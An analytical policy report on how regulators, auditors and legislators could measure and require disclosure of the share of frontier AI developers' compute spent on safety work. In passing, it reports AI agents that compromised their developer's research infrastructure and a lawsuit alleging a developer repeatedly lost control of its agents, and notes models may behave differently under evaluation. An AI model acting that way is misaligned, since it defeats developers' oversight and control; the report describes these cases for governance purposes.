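Section 1429 is a better basis for a rule on compute. It authorizes the office to adopt regulations to implement the act and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its explicitly incomplete list of examples includes information after incidents, plans for sharing information, and the delivery of frameworks to the office.

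A court would probably read the sentence together with the power to adopt regulations. If "consider" didn't mean "impose", as a developer could argue, the sentence would have almost no purpose, since an office doesn't need a law's permission to think about something. A developer could better argue that a breakdown of all its compute goes far beyond the examples, which concern incidents and documents that the act already requires.

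The office could respond by citing findings in which the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and says that safety depends partly on care in proportion to foreseeable risks. A figure in chip-hours is easier to standardize than a description of a company's safety culture. The office would still need to define safety work and show that the figures help it assess catastrophic risk.

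It could also make a rule requiring developers to report the chip-hours used by their internal agents and by the system that monitors them. These figures could go in the summaries of internal-use risks, which it will receive every quarter once the act takes effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, current guidance requires developers to file a summary within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. Reporting these chip-hours would be the easiest compute requirement to justify, because the risk from internal agents depends on how much they do and how much of it the developer checks.

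*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The act lets the office pass on internal-use summaries, so figures in them could reach California this way. Figures in the disclosure statement would need a different legal basis.

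The office does not appear to have proposed any rules on compute by December 2026. The governor announced its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Infobae reports that a new center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will help the office review developers' frameworks and will evaluate AI systems. The act doesn't give the center any right of access to a developer's models or records.

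### The state attorneys general

California's Office of Emergency Services has less power than New York's office. It can't demand more information than SB 53 provides for, inspect a developer, or add items to the internal-use summaries. It can adopt regulations that accept a federal reporting system in place of the state's own, but this wouldn't help it learn about compute.

The state's attorney general has much stronger powers to demand information. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate matters within their jurisdiction and subpoena documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The court generally checks whether the investigation is within the department's authority, the demand is specific enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. The state doesn't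 have to prove a violation first.

Relevance is the main limit on what the attorney general can ask about compute. SB 53 sets no standard for safety resources, so the attorney general would first have to suspect that the company had broken a promise in its framework or made a misleading claim about safety. California's Unfair Competition Law covers a much wider range of business conduct, which gives the attorney general more possible grounds for investigation.

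In the state's current suit against OpenAI, the attorney general can also use discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents, so the state could reasonably ask how much compute OpenAI used to monitor them and whether anyone requested more. OpenAI could ask the court to keep the answers confidential, but some might become public at trial.

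EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. Separately from the RAISE Act, state law lets her issue subpoenas when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business. As in California, she could demand compute figures only if they were relevant to a suspected violation.

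### Federal Trade Commission studies and investigations

The FTC, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has the broadest power to demand information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their organization, business, conduct, practices and management. It can do this for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court compared such an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is violating the law.

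The FTC has already used this power to study compute. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its staff reported a year later that the deals gave developers access to computing resources and required them to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The study concerned competition, and the report didn't show how developers divided their compute between safety and other work.

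A new FTC study could ask companies how they divide their compute among different uses, which clearly falls under their "business" and "practices". The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get White House approval before it sends the same questions to ten or more companies, but the FTC could cover most frontier developers with nine orders. The bigger obstacle is political, because the commissioners would have to vote for the study.

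A company that ignores an order faces a daily penalty, which the original law set at $100 and later adjustments have raised. Even the adjusted penalty is trivial for an AI developer, so the FTC would have to ask a court to enforce the order. The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information, but it can publish combined figures. It could report, for example, that five developers used between 1% and 6% of their compute for safety, without naming them. The EU's powers and the state laws don't give the public such figures.

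The FTC can also investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised that it used a fifth of its compute for safety, the FTC could demand records supporting the claim. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. There is no public evidence that this investigation covers how they divide their compute.

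### Congressional inquiries

Five US senators have already asked OpenAI about the share of its compute it uses for safety. In July 2023, the company announced that it would dedicate, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superhuman AI. A year later, after the leaders of that research team had left, the senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked whether the company would honor the commitment. OpenAI answered that it would, and that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company, but it gave no figures.

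A letter from senators has no legal force, so OpenAI could choose how to respond. A committee can issue a subpoena if the information serves a valid legislative purpose. A committee considering a bill such as the FRONTIER Act could easily show such a purpose, because it would need to know how developers use compute before deciding what they should report. If a witness defies a subpoena, Congress can refer the witness for prosecution or ask a court to order compliance, though either can take a long time.

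Trade secrecy protects companies less before a committee than before an agency. Committees often agree to keep commercial information confidential, but no general law forbids them to publish it. They can also summon executives to testify in public, and lying to a committee is a crime. A committee could therefore get a compute figure and publish it faster than any regulator, if its members wanted to. But the figure would cover one company at one time, and the company would choose how to calculate it unless the committee set a definition.

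### Securities filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose financial information even if no regulator requests it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees these filings, which contain the best public figures on Anthropic's compute. Anthropic's prospectus separates the cost of serving paying customers from other compute and infrastructure costs.

The filings group costs by accounting category, mainly cost of revenue, research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Safety research normally goes into research and development, along with experiments and final training runs. In annual reports covering 2027, a new accounting standard will require listed companies to break these categories down by type of cost, such as employee pay and depreciation. Depreciation will give some information about the chips a company owns, but rented compute isn't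 one of the required types, and none of the types shows what the compute was used for.

| Invented developer's cost | Amount | Likely line in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $1.4 billion | Research and development |
| Experiments | $5.6 billion | Research and development |
| Internal AI agents | $1.4 billion | Mostly research and development |
| Safety research | $0.7 billion | Research and development |
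| Serving customers | $4.9 billion | Mostly cost of revenue |

As with the FRONTIER bill's spending total, moving the whole $0.7 billion from safety to experiments would not change the research and development line. An auditor would have no reason to object, because the accounts would be correct either way.

Before a company lists its shares, SEC staff can ask it to add or clarify information, and the SEC later publishes this correspondence. The usual test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A safety share could pass if weak safety work threatened the business, for example by delaying a model's release or causing expensive lawsuits. So far, investors seem to have cared much more about the cost of serving customers. If a company put a safety share in its prospectus, investors could sue over a materially false figure without proving that the company intended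 to mislead them. This would make the figure more reliable than one in a blog post.

### Access for auditors

A law can require developers to hire independent auditors, so that the regulator doesn't have to examine their records itself. Infobae reports that Illinois's SB 315 requires independent compliance audits from the start of 2027. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but doesn't require them to give auditors any access.

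A compliance audit checks whether a developer does what the law or its own framework requires. If a developer commits in its framework to devote "appropriate" resources to safety, the auditor can check whether someone approved a safety budget. If it commits 5% of its compute, the auditor needs the job logs, because the developer's own total depends on how its staff labeled millions of jobs.

Suppose the auditor draws a random sample of 400 jobs that the developer labeled as safety research, with larger jobs more likely to be in the sample so that each one represents the same amount of compute. If 48 of them turn out to be capabilities work, 12% of the claimed safety compute is mislabeled:

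corrected share = 5% × (1 − 0.12) = 4.4%

With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about three percentage points on the 12%, so the corrected share is between 4.2% and 4.6%. The developer appears to have broken its promise.

But the staff may also have labeled some safety work as something else. If 1% of the other 95% of compute was actually safety research, the share rises by 0.95 percentage points to about 5.4%, enough to meet the promise. A sample of 400 of these jobs would contain only about four such cases, too few for a reliable estimate. To measure that part of the share to within 0.2 points, the auditor would have to examine about 8,600 jobs. An auditor who can read only policies and summaries can't do this check, and even one with full access to the logs would need help from the developer's staff or AI tools to classify that many jobs.

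## What "share of compute spent on safety" could mean

An auditor can find that 12% of a developer's claimed safety compute is mislabeled only if someone has defined safety research. A promise to use 5% for safety also needs a stated total, since 5% of all compute is more than 5% of research compute. Written out, the share is:

safety share = compute used for safety work ÷ total compute

Developers have some choice about both numbers. The hypothetical developer could truthfully report anything from 1% to 12.5% of all its compute as safety compute, without changing how it used its chips.

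### The total

The hypothetical developer's 5 × 10^26 FLOP of safety research is 5% of its total compute but 7.7% of its research compute, which is the 6.5 × 10^27 FLOP not used to serve customers.

Safety research's share of all compute falls when a company gains customers, even if its research stays the same. If customers used twice as much and the developer rented more chips to serve them, safety research would fall from 5% to 3.7% of all compute but stay at 7.7% of research compute. The research total is therefore better for comparing safety with capabilities work, but it depends on what counts as research. Excluding the internal agents, whose work is only partly research, would raise the developer's figure from 7.7% to 9.1%.

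Another choice is whether to count idle chips in the total. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose regular disclosures of compute use in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, and give an example in which 7% of a company's compute is idle. If a developer counts only the compute it uses, its safety share rises whenever it pauses other work and leaves the chips idle. If the invented developer stopped half of its experiments for a year and left those chips idle, safety research would rise from 5% to 6.25% of the compute in use.

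A pause can affect the share of compute spent on safety, as OpenAI's figures from summer 2026 show. After discovering on July 20 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company sharply cut its compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from then until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Because the total was much smaller, that majority doesn't show that OpenAI had moved much compute to safety.

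On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by using more chips on other models. The share of a single model's compute spent on safety can therefore change a lot while the company's total research barely changes.

The share also depends on the period measured. The invented developer's two rounds of safety evaluations take four weeks each. If the rest of its safety research is spread evenly over the year, safety takes about 7.6% of all compute in the evaluation weeks and 4.6% in the others, so a company that chose which week to measure could report either figure.

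### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The OpenAI pledge that US senators asked about used a third kind of total, the compute a company has secured by a certain date. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledges "20% of the compute we've secured to date" and further down adds "over the next four years".

The most literal reading of OpenAI's promise is that it would use up, over four years, a fifth of the compute it had bought or reserved by July 5, 2023. But the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the new team had "20% of OpenAI's compute", which sounds like a fifth of everything the company runs. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought.

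These readings differ greatly for a fast-growing company. Suppose the invented developer made the same pledge three years ago, when it had secured enough chips for 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Reading of the pledge | Safety compute owed this year | Share of this year's compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of what it had secured by then, spread evenly over four years | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2% |
| A fifth of everything it uses each year | 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 20% |

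The developer's 5 × 10^26 FLOP of safety research is two and a half times the amount it promised under the literal reading, and a quarter of the amount under the other reading. OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate the promised amount under any reading.

The announcement also didn't specify what work would count toward the pledge. OpenAI called the new Superalignment team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute". About half a dozen people familiar with that team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute. Even if they are right, OpenAI may not have broken the pledge, because it could count other teams' work, as it did in its answer to the senators.

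### What counts as safety compute

The invented developer's 5% covers work that its safety researchers started. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities and monitoring internal agents, which together take about 1.3% of all compute. Someone who counts those as routine operations instead of research would put safety research at 3.7%.

A stricter reader might count only work that does nothing to make models more capable. If that work uses a fifth of the compute spent on safety research, the share falls to 1% of all compute.

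A more generous count would include safety work that appears under other headings in the developer's accounts. Suppose that a fifth of the internal agents' compute, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP, goes to safety projects. Suppose also that another 2 × 10^26 FLOP of the final training run teaches the model to behave safely, through fine-tuning and part of the reinforcement learning. The developer also runs filters on customer traffic to catch misuse, such as attempts to get help with weapons. If the filters use a tenth of the compute for serving customers, they add 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

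| What counts as safety | FLOP | Share of all compute | Share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only safety research with no capability benefit | 1 × 10^26 | 1% | 1.5% |
| All safety research | 5 × 10^26 | 5% | 7.7% |
| Also safety work by internal agents | 7 × 10^26 | 7% | 10.8% |
| Also safety training of the released model | 9 × 10^26 | 9% | 13.8% |
| Also monitoring customers for misuse | 1.25 × 10^27 | 12.5% | Not meaningful |

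The last cell has no figure because the misuse filters are not part of research compute. Dividing 1.25 × 10^27 by research compute would give 19%, which looks close to OpenAI's 20%, but the numerator would include compute that the denominator leaves out. A published share should use a total that includes everything in the numerator.

Whether the misuse filters belong in a safety share depends on what the share is for. They protect the public and use a lot of compute. But that compute grows with sales, and a company would need some filters anyway to avoid lawsuits, so the amount is a poor measure of how hard the company is working to make future models safe. Larsen and Dean list such filters separately in their example, at 4% of compute, next to another 4% for research that doesn't advance capabilities, so readers can add the two or keep them apart. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures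 as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests three example categories, AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference. If a company reported only those, the filters could end up inside external inference.

Counting security as safety would make less difference to a share of compute than to a share of spending, because protecting model weights from theft takes engineers, locked-down hardware and slower procedures, but probably few AI chips.

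### Work that helps both safety and capabilities

Some work makes models safer and more capable at once, and no amount of record-keeping can decide how to count it.

**Interpretability** researchers study the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. They may learn to detect when a model is lying, or discover why it makes mistakes in arithmetic, which would help other researchers fix those mistakes. The purpose is usually safety, so a company that sorts work by purpose would count it as safety work.

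**Training on human feedback.** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed this method in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Companies now use it to train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A company would do much of this training even if it cared only about sales. One could count only the training on dangerous requests as safety compute, but the examples that make a model helpful also affect how safely it behaves.

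**Oversight research.** A safety team might train a model to find errors in code written by other models, so that people can supervise work they couldn't check themselves. The company could then sell the same model as a code reviewer, or use it to score answers when training the next model. The research would then have advanced capabilities, even though the safety team did nothing differently.

**Agents that switch tasks.** Suppose an agent processes 10 million tokens in one session. It uses 6 million to build a test for dangerous capabilities, 3 million to repair a company-wide software library, and 1 million to fix a training run for a stronger model. If the developer labels the whole session by its main task, all 10 million tokens count as safety work. If it counts tokens by task, the safety total is 6 million, or about 8.6 million if it divides the library repair in the same 6-to-1 ratio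 as the other two tasks. Dean and Larsen (2026) ask companies to log every workload with its GPU-hours and details such as the user, the model and the data. Such a log would show who started the session but not necessarily when the agent changed tasks.

The reported share depends on how a developer counts research that improves both safety and capabilities. Suppose that a fifth of the invented developer's safety research has no capability benefit, two fifths mainly improves safety but has some capability benefit, and two fifths helps both equally. The developer would report 5% of all compute if it counted everything with a safety purpose, 3% if it left out the research that helps both equally, and 1% if it counted only the research with no capability benefit.

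Anthropic uses the middle rule. Under it, a project that helps safety only slightly more than capabilities would apparently count in full, and the company's own staff or models have to judge which the project helps more. Anthropic still describes the resulting figures as conservative.

Anyone trying to slow down AI development would worry about the opposite error. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to avoid a limit, and would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a limit on capabilities work because that work takes most of a developer's research compute. It is less suitable for a safety share, because an activity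 that takes 0.5% of all compute would account for a tenth of the invented developer's safety research compute.

Classifying mixed work correctly can matter more than knowing how well safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who must fix a lab's compute shares before learning how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capabilities, the regulator's choice leaves the probability of a catastrophe at most 0.15 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would, in the paper's main case. If safety work might advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because a regulator who knew that it was speeding up development would spend the time and money saved on more safety research. Both gaps depend on risk figures that Gan assumed, so they are better evidence about which uncertainty matters than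 about how much risk there is.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on September 17, 2026, gives the most detailed published figure. It estimates that 6% of the company's compute for AI R&D went to safety work between July 13 and 20. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment research, interpretability and evaluations.

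Among compute that AI agents directed, the safety share was 12%. If that compute is part of the same R&D total, agents directed at most half of that total, because otherwise their safety work alone would exceed 6%. Sources describe the 12% figure slightly differently. Infobae refers to compute guided by agents, while Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, refers to research carried out by AI itself.

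The 6% is best compared with the invented developer's 7.7%, since both are shares of research compute. Anthropic estimates in its prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of its compute costs in the first half of 2026. Taking 6% of that 66% gives about 4% of all compute. This figure is rough because it combines a week of chip use with half a year of costs.

Gan points out that the 6% relies on best-effort labels. Anthropic doesn't keep accounts of compute by purpose, and says in its prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". One week is also a short sample, as the invented developer's evaluation weeks show.

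Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A lab could therefore devote a low share of its compute to safety but a much higher share of its researchers' time. Gan similarly assumes in the model that half of what a lab learns about safety at its usual level of effort needs no dedicated compute, and that the rest grows with the square root of safety compute. On those assumptions, doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% of total compute increases the rate of learning by about a fifth.

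The 6% figure is already changing as people repeat it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This describes a share of research compute as a share of all compute, and safety research as safety monitoring. It also presents two separate measurements as the ends of a range. Gan cites the 6% figure to support the assumption that a lab uses 5% of all its compute for safety and 50% for capability research. Safety would then take 9% of that lab's research compute, one and a half times Anthropic's 6%.

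OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure by December 2026.

### Counting AI labor

Developers could also report how much of their AI labor goes to safety, but the answer depends on whether they count agents, hours, tokens or tasks. Suppose that half of the invented developer's agent sessions are safety work. These are mostly quick checks of other agents' transcripts, which take an hour and 4 million tokens each. The capabilities sessions take two hours and 16 million tokens. For every 1,000 sessions, the figures might be:

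| Measure | Safety | Capabilities | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Agent-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Tokens | 2 billion | 8 billion | 20% |
| Tasks that the agent led | 25 | 225 | 10% |

Counting the average number of agents running at once would give the same 33% as agent-hours. The share of tokens is closest to the share of compute, as long as all the agents run on the same model. If the safety agents ran on a smaller model that used half as much compute per token, their share of compute would be 11% instead of 20%. The number of tasks led shows how much responsibility agents have, but a developer could raise it by splitting one task into ten.

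None of these measures covers the experiments that agents start. At 10^12 FLOP per token, an agent session of 16 million tokens takes about 11 chip-hours on H100s. A one-day experiment that the agent launches on 1,000 chips takes 24,000 chip-hours, more than 2,000 times as much. A developer should say whether it is reporting the compute used to run its agents or the compute used by the experiments they start.

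### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic tracks how much of its AI R&D its model Claude does. It used its own models to rate the work on an automation scale from Epoch AI. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from 1% in March. In more than 90% of the work, including that 26%, Claude either did large chunks under close human direction or worked with more autonomy. Anthropic says Claude did none of the measured R&D fully autonomously.

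The 26% figure covers all of Anthropic's AI R&D, so it doesn't show whether Claude leads a larger share of the safety work or of the capabilities work. The company's compute figures do separate the two. Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have a third party validate it, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own measurements. Until that monitoring begins, the ratings depend on Anthropic's judgment of its own product.

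The company also counted about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Monitors checked each action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. These figures don't show how much compute the monitoring used or what the agents were working on.

Besides its ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, OpenAI reports what kind of work its agents do. It sorts their tokens into six phases of research that Epoch AI defined: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and high-level planning was still a tiny fraction in August. This classification doesn't separate safety work from capabilities work, since writing code for a safety test and writing code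 for a stronger model would both count as building.

OpenAI uses another AI system to judge whether its agents succeed, and leaves out uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company warns that its data covers most agent use but not all, and that it counts everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including project managers. OpenAI's only breakdown by purpose covers the Astra experiments of July and August, and it measures chips instead of agents' work.

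### Safety staff

Headcount used to be the easiest way for outsiders to estimate a company's safety effort. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 16 people there still worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, down from about 30. Headcounts have the same definition problem as compute, because they may or may not include engineers who build misuse filters.

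Headcount also leaves out agents. Suppose a company has OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, and assigns 10% of its staff but only 5% of its agents' time to safety. For every 100 human workdays there are 310 agent-workdays, and safety gets 10 of the human workdays and 15.5 of the agent-workdays. That is 6.2% of all workdays, well below the 10% share of staff.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes researcher headcount and compute distribution in its list of measures that companies could track fairly easily, and suggests that outsiders could try to estimate both from public sources. It recommends testing models on AI research tasks and surveying staff to see whether AI is automating safety research more slowly than capabilities research. A survey could ask researchers how much of their work agents now do, and a company could compare the answers from its safety teams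 with those from other teams without labelling individual compute jobs.

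## Should developers have to disclose their safety share?

Anthropic chose to publish its 6% figure, and no law requires any developer to publish one. Some researchers want developers to use a minimum share of their budget or compute for safety. Others would only require them to report how they divide their compute. Setting a minimum means deciding how much is enough for every developer, while a reporting rule lets regulators, staff and customers judge each figure for themselves.

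### Calls for a minimum share

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024). They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which they considered comparable to spending on capabilities. Their proposal covers more than the safety research in the invented developer's accounts, since it includes work on reducing bias and on defenses against AI-enabled attacks. A third of the developer's $9.0 billion in development compute would be $3.0 billion, more than four times the $0.7 billion it spends on safety research.

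*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers use 25% of their compute for safety once a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The post puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% is based on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20% to 30% of capital costs. The analogy is weak because engineers know which safety systems a reactor needs, and nobody has such a list for AI. Tying the share to capability is more sensible, since a percentage that is ample for a weak model can be far too little for a dangerous one.

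Neither proposal would necessarily let outsiders check whether a company had complied. Bengio and colleagues asked governments to require incident reports, registration of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use, but did not ask for companies to disclose how much they spend on safety.

### Calls for disclosure

The Future of Life Institute publicly compares companies in its AI Safety Index, but the index's survey questions on internal deployment don't cover amounts of compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes measuring compute to track how far companies have automated AI development. Its categories therefore follow the stages of the work, such as pre-training, experiments and internal agents, and a company could fill in every one without revealing how much compute went to safety.

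Three proposals from autumn 2026 would have developers report safety work, or something close to it, separately from other compute use. Anthropic offers its own measurement as a model for other companies. Lifland wants auditors to verify regular reports on compute, as a first step toward slowing AI development. Larsen and Dean describe a detailed version with a new disclosure every two weeks. They aim to move compute out of capabilities research. In their example, capabilities research falls from about two thirds of a company's compute to 20%, while the share serving customers grows to 51%.

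| Proposal | Categories | Who would see the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Stages of development, internal agents, customers | Governments in confidence, perhaps with published industry totals |
| Anthropic | Safety work as a share of AI R&D compute | The public |
| Lifland | For example AI R&D, safety R&D, customers | Auditors, and preferably the public |
| Larsen and Dean | Capabilities R&D, other R&D, customers, misuse filters, idle chips | The public, with an auditor's check |

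In 2026, employees of AI companies made a broader request in an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier AI development. Responding to the letter in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they want the government and the public to see more of how companies automate AI research. If the automation became dangerous enough, they would support incentives for companies to move resources away from the riskiest work.

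No bill in Congress, California or New York appears to require developers to disclose their safety share by December 2026. The senators who questioned OpenAI in 2024 asked only about that company's pledge. The expert panel that advised California recommended disclosing the compute used to automate AI development, and the FRONTIER bill would count total development spending.

### The argument for mandatory disclosure

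The case for making developers publish their safety share has four premises:

1. The balance between safety and capabilities work affects how much risk a developer creates.
2. Outsiders cannot see that balance now.
3. A reported figure would be accurate enough to use.
4. Publishing the figure would improve what companies do.

If publishing the figure wouldn't change anyone's conduct and the other three premises held, developers should report it to a regulator but wouldn't need to publish it.

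### The balance and the risk

More compute makes capabilities research go faster, and there is some dispute about by how much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's part is below half once one counts the growth in research compute. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

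labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose the invented developer moved 5% of its compute from experiments to safety research, cutting experiments from 40% of all compute to 35%. If we treat experiments as the compute in the formula and hold labor constant, progress would slow by about 6% (0.875^0.45 ≈ 0.94). Compute for safety research would double, which on Gan's assumptions would make learning about safety roughly a fifth faster. Both formulas are guesses about how research works, but if they are even roughly right, the developer would lose little speed and learn noticeably more about safety.

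Critics can reply that outcomes matter more than inputs, since a developer that uses 2% of its compute well on safety may build safer models than one that wastes 10%. If tests could settle whether a model is dangerous, the safety share would add little. Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that a model might behave differently during evaluation. Tests also cover existing models, while much safety research concerns future ones. The share is therefore worth having alongside test results for now.

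A developer's safety share may also be small because safety research needs little compute. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic says of its own figure that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that simply training bigger models with more compute won't solve the open problems in safety. Interpretability work on a small model can take a few chips and several months of a researcher's time.

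Safety research may need little compute, so a low safety share doesn't necessarily mean that safety teams are short of it. This is a strong objection to a fixed minimum but a weaker one to disclosure, because a developer can also report the share of its safety teams' compute requests that it granted. If two developers both use 3% of their compute for safety, but one granted 95% of the compute its teams requested and the other granted 40%, the second has a problem that low compute needs don't explain. This number would need context too, because managers could discourage large requests and teams could inflate them.

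### What outsiders can see without a rule

An opponent of regulation could argue that companies will disclose the share voluntarily. Anthropic has started to, and according to Soni, it will publish its measurements regularly. Economic theory gives this argument some support. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers will assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, so nearly all sellers will disclose.

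The theory fits AI companies badly. It depends on buyers understanding what a company's silence means, but few chatbot customers know that a safety share exists. Companies also can't easily prove their figures, because there is no standard method for measuring them, a problem Anthropic itself raises. The developers with the lowest shares have the least reason to disclose them voluntarily.

Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, which would make its own numbers more reliable. But the company could end the arrangement, and no rule would require the same of companies that haven't offered to do this.

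### Relabeling

Once people judge companies by their safety share, companies have a reason to classify more of their work as safety. The invented developer could already report anything from 1% to 12.5% without lying, so an honest company with a strict definition could look worse than a careless one with a generous definition.

Larsen and Dean respond by counting work as capabilities if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They would also publish descriptions of a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company didn't count as capabilities work, with bigger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the claimed compute actually went to capabilities, the chance that at least one such project turned up in the sample would be:

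1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

If only 2% of the compute were mislabeled, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognize a capabilities project from its owner's short description.

Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't robust enough on its own, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that error would be acceptable for a capabilities share of 64%, as in their example, but too large for checking the invented developer's safety share of 5%. A rule based on their method could therefore check a limit on capabilities work much better than a minimum for safety work.

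People who want to slow AI development might also stop counting safety work separately. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves hard to apply, one option is to stop exempting narrow safety activities from the capabilities total. Regulators would then get a figure that companies couldn't easily manipulate, but it would no longer show the safety share.

Self-reported figures can be inaccurate, as US nursing homes show. The government's public ratings used to rely on the homes' own unaudited reports of how many nurses they had on duty in the two weeks before an inspection. When the government switched to payroll records in 2018, Kaiser Health News found that staffing was lower at seven in ten homes, with an average drop of 12%. If a developer overstated its safety share by that much, a reported 5% would really be 4.4%, which is still close enough to distinguish it from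 2% or 10%. The harder problem for safety compute is how to count work that serves both safety and capabilities. Payroll-style records wouldn't solve it, because they depend on clear categories, such as who counts as a nurse.

The third premise therefore holds for large differences and for changes within one company that keeps the same method, but not for ranking companies a percentage point or two apart unless they all use the same definition.

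### How publication could change conduct

Companies that need scarce researchers have to care what those researchers think of them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite the practice to please Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Amodei is also praising his own company's strategy, so this is weak evidence.

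Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, makes a similar argument about outside critics in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says critics succeed partly because companies fear that staff will conclude they work for the bad guys and leave. A published safety share would give critics and staff a number to argue about, and staff would often know whether it was true.

Larsen and Dean also expect disclosure to have an effect inside the company. If executives could face liability for a false figure, they and the board would want to check it themselves. A company that had never counted its safety compute would have to start.

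### Evidence from other industries

Most research on what happens when governments make companies disclose information has looked at results, such as injuries, rather than inputs, such as spending.

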